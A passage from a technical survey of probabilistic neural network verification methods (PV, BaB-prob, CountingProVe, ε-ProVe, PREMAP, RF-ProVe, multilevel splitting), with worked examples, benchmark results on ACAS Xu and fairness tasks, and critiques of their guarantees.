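In the first round, the upper-right quarter is all violating and the two lower quarters are all safe. The diagonal border runs through the upper-left quarter, which is mixed. In each later round, every mixed square splits into one violating, one safe and two mixed squares, so the number of mixed squares doubles and the gap between the bounds halves. Narrowing the gap to less than 0.001 takes nine rounds and 1,025 tests, including the initial test of the full square.

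PV follows the same plan with an imperfect but fast test:

1. Start with the whole region as one undecided box, and with bounds of 0 and 1.
2. Take a batch of the undecided boxes with the greatest probability.
3. Bound the network's output over each of these boxes.
4. If the output bounds prove that a box is all violating, add its probability to the lower bound. If they prove that it is all safe, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
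5. Halve each box that is still undecided along one input, and return to step 2.

Choosing the most probable boxes makes sense because settling them narrows the gap the most. PV uses a quick calculation to estimate the output bounds that halving each input would give, then makes the split with the best estimated bounds.

### Bounding the output over a box

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. In the lower-right quarter of the square, where x1 is between 1/2 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1/2, the first hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1/2 and the second between 0 and 1. N is therefore between −1 and 1/2, which leaves the box undecided even though it contains no violations. The upper bound is loose because it combines the highest value of the first unit with the lowest value of the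 second, and no single input produces both.

PV uses a tighter method called CROWN, which bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs. On this box, x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the sign of the first unit's weighted sum can vary. The straight line z/2 + 1/4 lies on or above ReLU(z) over that range. The second unit is never negative before the ReLU, so its output is simply x1 − x2. Together these give

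N ≤ (x1 + x2 − 1)/2 + 1/4 − (x1 − x2) = −x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/4.

The right-hand side is at most 1/4 on the box. This is better than 1/2, but it doesn't prove the box safe. If PV cuts the box into four, the same method proves three of the parts safe. The part that touches (1/2, 1/2) stays undecided, with an upper bound of 1/8.

The imperfect test therefore needs more cuts than the perfect one. After the first round on the running example, it has settled only the lower-left quarter, and the bounds are 0 to 0.75 instead of 0.25 to 0.50.

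### Why the bounds are certain, and when they close

The proof of soundness is short. Let V be the union of the boxes that the tool has proved to be all violating, and S the union of those it has proved to be all safe. The output bounds are valid, so every input in V is a violation and no input in S is. If p is the true violation rate, then

Pr[V] ≤ p and Pr[S] ≤ 1 − p, so Pr[V] ≤ p ≤ 1 − Pr[S].

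PV reports these two ends as its bounds. The argument holds at every step, whichever boxes the tool selects and however it cuts them. It assumes exact arithmetic, because Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors.

Completeness, which means that the tool always reaches a verdict in finite time, needs more. Boetius and colleagues prove it under these conditions:

- The quantity under test is not exactly at its limit. If a rate must be at most 2% and is exactly 2%, the bounds can close in on 2% forever without settling the question.
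- The output lands exactly on the threshold between safe and violating with probability zero.
- The output bounds close in on the true output as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both do this.
- The tool eventually selects every box that has positive probability, and it eventually cuts every input.

Under these conditions, any input whose output is strictly above or below the threshold eventually falls in a box small enough for the output bounds to determine which side it is on.

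The running example fails the threshold condition because N is exactly 0 on a triangle of area 1/4. The bounds still close because interval arithmetic happens to be exact there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Boetius and colleagues consider the condition mild because the user can move the threshold slightly. But if outputs of exactly 0 count as violations, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.01 lowers the violation rate from 62.5% to 36.75%.

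The theorem also doesn't cover the version of PV used in the experiments. That version's rule for choosing which input to cut performed best, but it can leave an input uncut indefinitely. The theorem does cover a variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals, and this variant runs about as fast.

### Other distributions and fairness

PV needs a formula for the probability of a box, but the inputs don't have to be equally likely. In the running example, suppose x2 has density 2·x2. A box where x1 runs from a to b and x2 from c to d then has probability (b − a)(d² − c²). The upper-right quarter now has probability 0.375 and the lower half 0.25, so the bounds after the first round of perfect tests become 0.375 and 0.75. The true rate is 7/12, or about 0.583. The boxes and output bounds are the same as before.

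Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, so PV treats them as a linear transformation of independent ones and adds that transformation to the front of the network. If an input is unbounded, PV cuts its range first at 0 and then at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The outermost box soon has so little probability that PV stops selecting it. For integer inputs, PV rounds the ends of each new box to whole numbers so that it doesn't spend time on the gaps between them.

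Fairness conditions combine several probabilities. For demographic parity, PV bounds four in parallel: the probabilities of being disadvantaged, being advantaged, being disadvantaged and approved, and being advantaged and approved. It then uses these bounds to compute a range for the ratio of the disadvantaged group's approval rate to the advantaged group's. Suppose each group makes up half the population, the probability of being disadvantaged and approved is between 0.20 and 0.24, and the probability of being advantaged and approved is between 0.22 and 0.26. The ratio is then between 0.77 and 1.09, so it could be above or below the required 0.8. If further splitting narrows the two ranges to 0.21–0.22 and 0.23–0.25, the ratio is at least 0.84 and the network passes.

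### Why dimension matters so much

Suppose a tool cuts each side of a d-dimensional box into m parts, giving m^d small boxes. A smooth border between safe and violating inputs passes through roughly m^(d − 1) of them. These boxes stay undecided and together fill about 1/m of the volume. Halving the gap between the bounds means doubling m, which multiplies the number of border boxes by 2^(d − 1). This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine. To reach a gap of one percentage point, the tool must handle about 100 border boxes in two dimensions but about 100 million in five.

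Inputs that don't affect the output need not increase the number of boxes. If the running example had three more inputs that the network ignored, cutting every input nine times would turn its 256 mixed boxes into 34 billion. A tool that never cuts the ignored inputs would still have only 256. PV's trial cuts help it avoid cutting such inputs. They can't help much with an image, where thousands of small changes can each affect the output. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once gives about 10^236 boxes.

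### What PV measured

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, with all inputs in the region equally likely, they compared it with two other tools. ProVe_SLR computes the exact rate, and ε-ProVe gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence:

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
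| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | at most 3.61% in 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | at most 0.73% in 20 s |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | at most 4.52% in 57 s |

After an hour, the bounds are tight enough to rank all three networks with certainty. For N4,3 and N5,8, PV's upper bound after ten seconds is lower than the one ε-ProVe took about a minute to find. But PV was both tighter and faster than ε-ProVe on only 13 of the 36 networks. ProVe_SLR's times come from its authors, who used more powerful hardware.

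The results also fit the estimate for five inputs, in which the gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of boxes. Sixty times as much computing should then narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, it narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for both N4,3 and N5,8, and by a factor of about 7 for N4,9. Certain bounds take much more computing here than sampling does. For N4,3, about 10,000 random samples would give an interval as narrow as PV's one-hour result, with 99% confidence.

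PV's largest advantage is over SpaceScanner, which took 33 minutes on average, compared with 21 seconds for PV. The task is to determine how likely each of the ACAS Xu network N1,1's five advisories is when each of 25 reference inputs varies slightly. Over these 125 problems, PV took a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. SpaceScanner's developers reported its time and used better hardware. The two sets of reference inputs differ because Boetius and colleagues had to draw theirs at random. Only two of the network's five input variables vary in these problems, which suits a method that splits boxes.

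FairSquare, the 2017 fairness checker, also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds them with slow calls to a logical solver. Its benchmark involves checking two fairness conditions under three input distributions on three tiny networks, which have two or three inputs and at most two hidden units. PV solved four more of these problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17 seconds, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657 seconds.

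Since these networks are so small, Boetius and colleagues created a harder benchmark called MiniACSIncome. Its networks predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV has to determine whether the networks satisfy demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest version uses only the person's sex, and larger versions add inputs such as age, education and working hours, up to a total of eight. The input distribution is a Bayesian network fitted to the data, which models how the variables depend on one another.

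All the inputs are discrete, so one can also try every combination. This was faster than PV with up to three inputs, but slower with four (38,000 combinations) or more. PV solved the versions with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight (2.4 billion combinations). A graphics processor could probably run a network with ten hidden units on all 2.4 billion within minutes, so the comparison partly reflects the use of a desktop computer.

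Network size had little effect on PV's running time. With four inputs, PV took about as long on a layer of 10,000 units as on a layer of ten. PV's work depends on how complicated the border between "yes" and "no" is, and a larger network doesn't necessarily have a more complicated border. Boetius and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to tasks that need larger networks, because the larger networks were no more accurate on this one.

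### Splitting on units instead of inputs

Modern decision verifiers often split on a hidden unit instead of an input. One branch assumes the unit's weighted sum is at least 0, and the other assumes it is negative. The ReLU is then linear in each branch, which tightens the output bounds. But counting requires the probability of each branch, which is hard to compute because the branches are no longer boxes.

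*BaB-prob* brings this kind of splitting to probabilistic verification. Each branch is a list of units assumed active and units assumed inactive. Linear bounds on the output and on each of these units turn the branch into two sets of linear inequalities:

- The lower bound on the branch's probability is the chance that the output's lower bound is above 0, the lower bounds of all the "active" units are at least 0, and the upper bounds of all the "inactive" units are below 0.
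- The upper bound swaps every lower bound for the matching upper bound, and the reverse.

Every input that meets the strict set is in the branch and has an output above 0, and every input in the branch with an output above 0 meets the loose set. Adding up the bounds for each branch gives bounds on the overall probability that the output is above 0. The tool then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds.

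The running example shows the difference from box splitting. Before any split, CROWN's linear functions can show that N is above 0 wherever x1 + 3·x2 > 3, and that it can be above 0 only where x2 > x1/3. These areas are 1/6 and 5/6. The bounds then develop as follows:

| Units split | Branches | Bounds on Pr[N > 0] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/6 to 5/6 |
| second | 2 | 3/8 to 5/6 |
| both | 4 | 3/8 exactly |

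Once a branch fixes every unit, its linear bounds are exact. A network has finitely many units, so splitting on units always ends if the tool can compute the probabilities exactly, whereas box splitting never quite reaches 3/8. In the worst case, though, splitting on units means listing every activation region.

The order of the splits matters. One version of the tool splits units layer by layer, starting with the first. A unit in the first layer is an exact linear function of the inputs, so the condition on it introduces no error. Another version estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. It considers only units whose sign the linear bounds leave undetermined with a probability of at most 1%, and splits the one with the largest estimated improvement.

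*BaB-prob* reports tests on images with added Gaussian noise. The tool had two minutes to decide whether the correct label beats one randomly chosen wrong label with at least 95% probability. The comparison includes PROVEN, an earlier method that uses linear bounds once, without splitting. Each row for the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs covers 30 images, and the other rows come from VNN-COMP 2025, a verification competition:

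| Problem | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 784 | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
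| VNN-COMP, safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| VNN-COMP, cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| VNN-COMP, linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| VNN-COMP, ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |

Splitting on units is clearly better when there are many inputs. PV is better on ACAS Xu and linearizenn, which have only four or five. PV came second on the small control problems in cersyve, however, so the number of inputs doesn't decide every case. The tests may also have put PV at a disadvantage, because it relies on processing many boxes at once and was limited to four or eight in most cases. A larger batch might make PV faster, but it would still do poorly on images.

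### Where the certainty is lost

The theorem behind *BaB-prob* assumes that the tool knows the probability of each set of inequalities. In the experiments, computing these probabilities took too long, so the tool estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. For a "yes" verdict, the stated confidence is at least

1 − exp(−n·g² / (2V + 2g/3)),

where n is the number of samples per branch and g is the distance from the estimated lower bound to the 95% threshold. V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the branches, where p is a branch's lower bound.

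With one branch, an estimate of 96% gives practically 100% confidence, while an estimate of 95.1% gives only about 66%. The tool keeps running until the confidence reaches 99.99% or time runs out. In the experiments, more than 99.5% of the verdicts reached that level, and the rest still counted as successes.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the formula is for a single check planned in advance, but the tool checks after each round of splitting. If a run includes 1,000 checks, each with an error probability of 0.01%, the probability of at least one error could be as high as 10%.

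The larger problem is that random sampling can answer the same question directly. If the estimate is at least 0.3 percentage points from the threshold, 100,000 runs of the network are enough to answer the 95% question with 99.99% confidence, by the same formula. For the networks in the table, that should take a modern graphics processor seconds at most. Sampling many branches separately is less precise because their errors add up. With many small branches, V approaches 0.95 instead of 0.0475, and the estimate must be at least 1.3 points from the threshold. Splitting on units is therefore worthwhile only if the tool can bound the branch probabilities with certainty.

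### Placing the cuts near the border

PV always cuts a box in the middle, although the border between safe and violating inputs may be elsewhere. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and violates its property when that input is above 0.3. Two cuts, at 0.29 and 0.31, would leave 2% of the range undecided, while halving takes six cuts to make the undecided part that small.

In their April 2026 paper on probabilistic hulls, Li and colleagues use samples to choose where to split. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with the Gaussian distribution of the inputs, which makes its probability easy to compute. The method takes the most probable undecided box, draws points in it and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts the output by dividing the inputs into boxes, and tests each of these boxes with CROWN.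 Bad samples can make the splits inefficient, but the bounds remain correct because they depend only on what CROWN proves.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the hull method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through the network's linear regions, left 4.6% to 12.0% after 145 to 747 seconds. The hull method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar on ordinary processor cores, so the times aren't directly comparable. But ProbStar proved more violations on eight of the nine networks. For N1,6, it showed that at least 0.28% of the probability is unsafe, while the hull method's lower bound was zero.

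The gaps remain wide because the method stops once every undecided box has a probability of 0.001% or less, and thousands of these boxes can remain. An undecided total of 7.6% means at least 7,600 boxes. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where the limit per box was 0.1%, between 8% and 65% of the probability stayed undecided. ProbStar left 36% to 83% undecided on the same problems and took longer.

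Li and colleagues also report that "branch and bound" timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. They credit this baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but it always halves the longest side, so it lacks PV's rule for choosing which input to cut. The comparison shows that well-placed cuts help, but it doesn't establish that the hull method beats PV. The ACAS Xu results also can't be compared with PV's, because Li and colleagues use Gaussian instead of uniform inputs and a different property under the same name. They count an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas the original property 2 forbids it from having the highest.

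All these methods assume the user knows the input distribution exactly. Interval belief structures relax this assumption by assigning probability to whole intervals without fixing how it is spread inside them, so the resulting bounds hold for every distribution consistent with those probabilities.

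## Randomized bounds and lists of violating regions

Exact counting by repeated halving takes too long on networks with five inputs, so Marzari and colleagues combined it with random choices in a method called CountingProVe. It cuts the region at random until a small box remains, counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up to the full region. The resulting bounds are probabilistic. Later work by the same group lists the regions where violations lie.

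### One random path to a small box

To find a lower bound, CountingProVe repeats these steps t times:

1. Try an exact count on the current box, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If it finishes, go to step 5.
2. Otherwise, draw random inputs from the box and keep those that violate the property.
3. Find the median of these violating inputs along one input variable and cut the box there, so that each part holds about half of the violations.
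4. Keep one part at random, discard the other, and return to step 1 with the next input variable.
5. After s cuts, divide the violating volume in the small box by the volume of the original region. Multiply the result by 2^s and by a safety factor of 2^(−β).

The smallest of the t results is the lower bound.

In the running example, the violating inputs form a trapezoid of area 3/8, and their median along x1 is 5/8. A cut there leaves a violating area of 3/16 on each side, so doubling gives 3/8 whichever side the method keeps. A poor cut at x1 = 1/2 leaves violating areas of 1/8 and 1/4, so the estimate is either 1/4 or 1/2, and the average of the two is still 3/8.

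The average is right for any choice of cuts. A coin flip decides which side to keep, so each violating input survives a cut with probability 1/2 and ends up in the final box with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s cancels this. If p is the true violation rate, the result X of one run therefore has an average of 2^(−β)·p, and Markov's inequality gives

Pr[X > p] ≤ E[X]/p = 2^(−β).

With β = 0.02, the right-hand side is 98.6%, so a single run guarantees almost nothing. But the smallest of t results is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

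CountingProVe computes an upper bound on the violation rate by repeating the procedure on the negated property. This gives a lower bound on the share of safe inputs, and subtracting it from 1 gives the upper bound, again with an error probability of at most 0.8%.

Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence for the whole interval, but they prove this level only for each end separately. The probability that at least one end is wrong may be as high as 1.6%, so their proof guarantees only 98.4% confidence for the interval. Raising t from 350 to 383 would restore the 99%.

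The same confidence is available with fewer runs and a larger β, but the interval is then wider. Marzari and colleagues tried several settings on a two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%:

| β | Runs | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 s |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 min |
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.50% | 34 min |

The exact counter took 196 minutes on this network. On the networks with five and ten inputs, which the exact counter couldn't finish, CountingProVe took two to five hours.

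### Results on ACAS Xu

For property 2 of ACAS Xu, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals 2.83 percentage points wide on average. The last column below comes from the paper on safe regions, in which Marzari and colleagues also estimated the safe share of each region from a million random samples:

| Network | CountingProVe | Time | Rate from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
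| N2,1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min | 0.75% |
| N2,7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min | 2.65% |
| N3,3 | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min | 0% |
| N4,3 | 1.30% to 3.61% | 243 min | 1.44% |
| N4,9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 min | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 241 min | 2.26% |

All the sampled rates lie inside the intervals, mostly close to the lower end. The upper bounds are loose because the safety factor applies to the safe share, which is close to 100%. Multiplying that share by 2^(−0.02) lowers it by 1.4 percentage points, even if the network has no violations. Uneven cuts loosen the bounds further. Marzari and colleagues report that property 3 holds on all 45 networks, yet the published upper bounds for it are between 2.26% and 2.88%.

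Random sampling gives much narrower intervals than CountingProVe here, in far less time. Each million-sample estimate took about half a second, and the one for N2,7 has a 99% confidence interval of roughly 2.61% to 2.69%. CountingProVe used 3 million samples to choose each cut, so the samples for its first cut alone would have given a far narrower interval than the one it returned after four hours. PV's certain bounds after one hour are also narrower than CountingProVe's for N4,3 and N4,9, although the two tools ran on different hardware.

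CountingProVe has no clear advantage at lower violation rates either, because it finds the median by uniform sampling. If violations are too rare to appear in the samples, it has to cut at random, and the final box will probably contain no violations.

### What polynomial time means here

Marzari and colleagues argue that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time under two assumptions. The number of samples and the time limit for the exact count must grow at most polynomially with the problem size N, and every cut must shrink the problem by at least a fixed fraction. After about log N cuts, the remaining problem has constant size, so even a slow exact counter can finish it.

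The number of cuts in the experiments is chosen by taking N to be the number of grid points in the input region, which is about 10^15 for five inputs with three decimal digits each. The claim of polynomial time is weak with this N, because running the network on every grid point also takes time polynomial in N. Time polynomial in the number of inputs and digits would be a stronger claim, and it is plausible if the number of samples per cut stays fixed.

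The assumption about shrinking can fail. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and all violations are spread evenly below 0.01, so their median is 0.005. If the method keeps the upper part, the box shrinks by only 0.5%, and the next cut may not shrink it any more than that.

Even if both assumptions hold, the bound may be far from the true rate. A program that always returns 0 also gives a valid lower bound in polynomial time. A fast method that always came within a fixed factor of the true rate would contradict the hardness results, but CountingProVe doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

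Taking the minimum of many runs also makes the bound looser. With the poor cut at x1 = 1/2 in the running example, the smallest of 350 results is almost certainly 1/4, before the safety factor. Small imbalances also add up over many cuts. If each of 45 cuts splits the violations 49 to 51, the smallest of 350 results is typically about a third below the true rate.

### Labelling boxes by sampling

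The AllDNN-Verification problem is to find the whole set of safe inputs, or the whole set of violating inputs, instead of its size. It is at least as hard as counting, because adding up the sizes of the listed regions gives the count. Marzari and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate list of boxes, which they compute with a tool called ε-ProVe:

1. Draw n random inputs from a box and run the network on them.
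2. If all of them are safe, label the box safe. If all are violations, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat the procedure on each part, until the parts reach a minimum size set by ε.

ε-ProVe doesn't prove anything about the inputs between the samples, so a safe box may contain some violations. By the rule for clean samples, at least a fraction R of a single box is safe, with confidence 1 − R^n. For m boxes to meet this standard together with confidence α, the number of samples per box must satisfy

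n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

With R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, this comes to about 3,200 samples. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. This guarantees that at most 0.5% of each box labelled safe violates the property.

The proof for ε-ProVe counts only the boxes the method returns, but the method can make a mistake on any box it tests. With up to 18 cuts in a row, it could test about 524,000 boxes, and the confidence could fall to 98.7%. But when an exact counter checked the 252 boxes labeled safe for one small network, it found violations in only two, filling less than 0.05% of each.

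If boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the safe set exactly, ε-ProVe also guarantees that its list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the set, where d is the number of inputs and k is at least 3. The running example does not meet this condition, because boxes cannot exactly fill a region with a diagonal border.

The theorem also requires R > 1 − ε^d, where each input ranges from 0 to 1. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and R = 99.5%, ε would have to be above 0.35. The boxes would then need sides longer than the input range, so the theorem guarantees no coverage at the settings Marzari and colleagues used. An ε of 0.01 would require about 160 billion samples per box.

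The measured coverage was nevertheless high:

| Network | Safe boxes | Share labelled safe | Safe share from random samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| N2,7 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 97.35% | 23.6 s |
| N4,9 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4.3 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |

A small error in the safe share can mean a large error in the violation rate. For N2,1, ε-ProVe missed less than 2% of the safe inputs, but the share of all inputs it did not label safe was 2.53%, more than three times the true violation rate.

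The placement of the cuts greatly affected speed. The best rule was to look for the cut that best separated safe from violating samples. Choosing the input variable at random instead produced 9 to 13 times as many boxes on N2,1 and took four to five minutes.

### Polytopes with a proof

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sampled labels with proofs. Its tool, also called PREMAP, uses linear bounds like CROWN's. If outputs above 0 are violations, the inputs where the lower bound is above 0 form a polytope inside the violating set. Using the upper bound instead gives a polytope that contains the whole violating set.

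In the running example, the first lower bound gives the triangle of area 1/6 found earlier. PREMAP then cuts the region and computes new bounds for each part. If it cuts at x2 = 1/2, the upper half gives the larger triangle x1 + 2·x2 > 2, whose area is 1/4. Splitting on the second hidden unit instead produces two polytopes that together cover an area of exactly 3/8.

PREMAP uses random samples only to decide which part to cut next and to adjust the linear bounds, so, as with probabilistic hulls, bad samples can't make the polytopes it lists wrong. However, the published procedure for checking whether the rate reaches a target compares an estimate of the total volume with that target. The result is only as reliable as the estimate, unless the user computes the volumes exactly.

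Zhang and colleagues illustrate PREMAP with a network that takes a vehicle's position and chooses one of four parking lots. An exact method needed 7 to 20 polytopes per lot and about 52 minutes. PREMAP needed three or four polytopes and about one second, and covered 92% to 96% of the exact set.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extend PREMAP to convolutional image networks, which have many more units to split on. In one application, a sticker or sunbeam covers part of a traffic sign, and the method estimates how many patterns in the covered patch leave the prediction unchanged. They report that their version is at least ten times faster on control tasks and finishes about three times as many of the harder patch problems within the time limit. It also provides confidence intervals for the estimated volumes.

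### Learning a short list

A list of thousands of regions is hard for an engineer to interpret. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) allow a small error to keep the list short. The user sets a coverage c, an error limit ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the listed regions must contain at least a share c of the target set, and at most a share ε of their combined volume may lie outside it.

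Their tool, RF-ProVe, treats this as a learning problem. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains a collection of small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only target inputs, draws fresh samples inside them, and discards any box where a sample falls outside the target set. The number of samples per box is

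n = ln δ / ln R,

which is about 1,380 for δ = 0.001 and R = 99.5%.

They compared the tools on four control tasks, where the target set was the inputs for which the network chooses a given action. The table gives the number of regions and the time:

| Task | Coverage wanted | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90% | 15 in 12.8 s | 122 in 0.65 s | 15 in 0.3 s |
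| Balancing a pole | 75% | 66 in 32 s | 72 in 2 s | 22 in 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75% | 97 in 85 s | 440 in 12 s | 42 in 59 s |
| Formation flying | 90% | 1,002 in 656 s (covered 79%) | 4,929 in 260 s (covered 85%) | 136 in 66 s |

RF-ProVe's lists had the fewest regions or tied for the fewest, and at most 0.3% of their volume was wrongly included. PREMAP's lists contain no wrongly included inputs, which RF-ProVe can't guarantee. Without the fresh samples, RF-ProVe's list for the landing task had 190 boxes and an error of 3.54%, instead of 42 boxes and 0.3%.

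The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, for several reasons:

- The 99.9% confidence applies to one box at a time. With 136 boxes, the chance that at least one exceeds the error limit could be about 13%. Dividing δ among 1,000 boxes would fix this but would double the samples per box.
- If a box already contains enough training inputs, RF-ProVe accepts it without fresh samples. But the tree chose the box's borders to fit those same inputs, so they are not an independent test.
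- The boxes may overlap, while the proof adds up their volumes as if they didn't. Two boxes that share most of their correct inputs but have separate errors could together exceed the limit.
- The coverage theorem needs far more training data. With trees of depth 5, as in the experiments, it requires more than 1.4 million inputs for a two-input network, and the number grows 32-fold with each further input.

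The reported coverage therefore rests on a separate estimate from 10,000 random samples.

### Using a list, and the cost of errors

Marzari and colleagues propose shielding as a use for such lists, but none of their three papers tests it. For a property of a single output, a shield doesn't need a list, because the network has to run on the current input anyway and a program can check directly whether the input and output violate the property. A list is more useful for looking ahead. A robot's planner could use it to choose a route that avoids the violating regions, without running the network on every possible future input. Engineers can also use the list to see which conditions the violations share.

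For retraining, a list that lies inside the violating set is safer, because a safe input on the list could lead engineers to change behaviour that was already right. For avoidance, a missing violation is usually the worse error, so the list should enclose the violating set. With the first linear bounds in the running example, avoiding only the inner triangle misses 56% of the violations, while avoiding the enclosing polytope misses none but also rules out 73% of the safe inputs.

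An engineer could use ε-ProVe to allow only inputs in the boxes it labels safe. For N2,7 this blocks 4.31% of the region, although only about 2.65% is violating, so at least 1.66% of the region is blocked unnecessarily. The allowed boxes may also contain violations, which the guarantee limits to 0.5% of the boxes' volume. That much would be 18% of all the violations.

The violation rate for N4,9 is only 0.15%, so even with the guarantee, every violation could lie in a box labelled safe. Raising R to 99.99% would limit the missed violations to about 0.01% of the region, but each box would need about 50 times as many samples.

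## Estimating very small violation rates

If the violation rate is one in a billion, a million uniform samples will almost certainly contain no violations. Plain sampling then estimates the rate as zero, and CountingProVe has no violating inputs from which to compute a median. Two families of methods steer the samples towards violations. Multilevel splitting does this in stages, while importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution and corrects the estimate for the change.

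### Raising the threshold in stages

Multilevel splitting goes back to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particles passing through matter. The method needs a score s(x) that is 0 or more exactly when x violates the property and tends to rise as x gets closer to a violation. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the correct label.

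For any levels L1 < L2 < … < LK = 0, the violation rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L1] · Pr[s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1] · … · Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L(K−1)].

As with the nested bodies for estimating a polytope's volume, each factor can be easy to estimate even if the product is tiny. The adaptive version of the method chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from the input distribution and compute their scores.
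2. Set the level to the score that the top tenth of the particles reach, or to 0 if that score is above 0.
3. Record the share of particles at or above the level, and discard the others.
4. If the level is 0, multiply the recorded shares and return the result.
5. Otherwise, copy random survivors until there are N particles again. Move each copy with a Markov chain, then go back to step 2.

If all inputs are equally likely, each move of the chain in step 5 proposes a small random change to the particle and accepts it only if the new input is still in the region and still scores at or above the level. After enough moves, the particle is nearly a fresh random draw from the inputs that meet both conditions.

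Suppose the running example, N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), now violates its property only when N is above 0.999. This happens in a tiny area next to the corner (1, 1). For any c between 0 and 1, N is above c on an area of 3(1 − c)²/8, so the true rate is 3.75 × 10^−7. With perfect draws at every stage, the levels would be close to these:

| Stage | Level for N | Share that passes | Area above the level |
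|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.1 | 10^−2 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.1 | 10^−3 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.1 | 10^−4 |
| 5 | 0.9948 | 0.1 | 10^−5 |
| 6 | 0.9984 | 0.1 | 10^−6 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 3.75 × 10^−7 |

Seven stages are enough to reach the violations. A batch of 10,000 uniform samples would contain one only about once in 270 attempts.

### A rate of one in a billion

A rate of 10^−9 takes nine stages, each with a share of 0.1. In the ideal case, where the N particles at each stage are independent draws, the relative variance of each recorded share is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·N) = 9/N. These variances approximately add up over the nine stages, giving 81/N. With 10,000 particles per stage this is 0.0081, so the relative standard error is its square root, 9%. Plain sampling needs about 1.2 × 10^11 draws for the same precision. The error of splitting grows slowly as violations get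 rarer, because a rate ten times smaller adds only one stage.

The ideal case leaves out the Markov chain moves and the dependence between particles. The nine stages require eight refills, and if every particle makes 1,000 moves per refill, the network has to run 80 million times. This is still about 1,500 times fewer runs than plain sampling needs. After each refill, every survivor has ten copies on average, and the copies stay close together if the chain is too short. The true error is then larger than 9%, and a user can measure it only by repeating the whole procedure.

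The score also has to guide the particles towards the violations. If it were −1 on every safe input and 1 on every violation, the level would stay at −1 and the particles would move at random. A misleading score is harder to notice than a flat one. If the violations lie on a narrow peak and a broad area elsewhere contains safe inputs with fairly high scores, the early stages may keep mostly particles from the broad area and lose the few near the peak.

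### Splitting on trained networks

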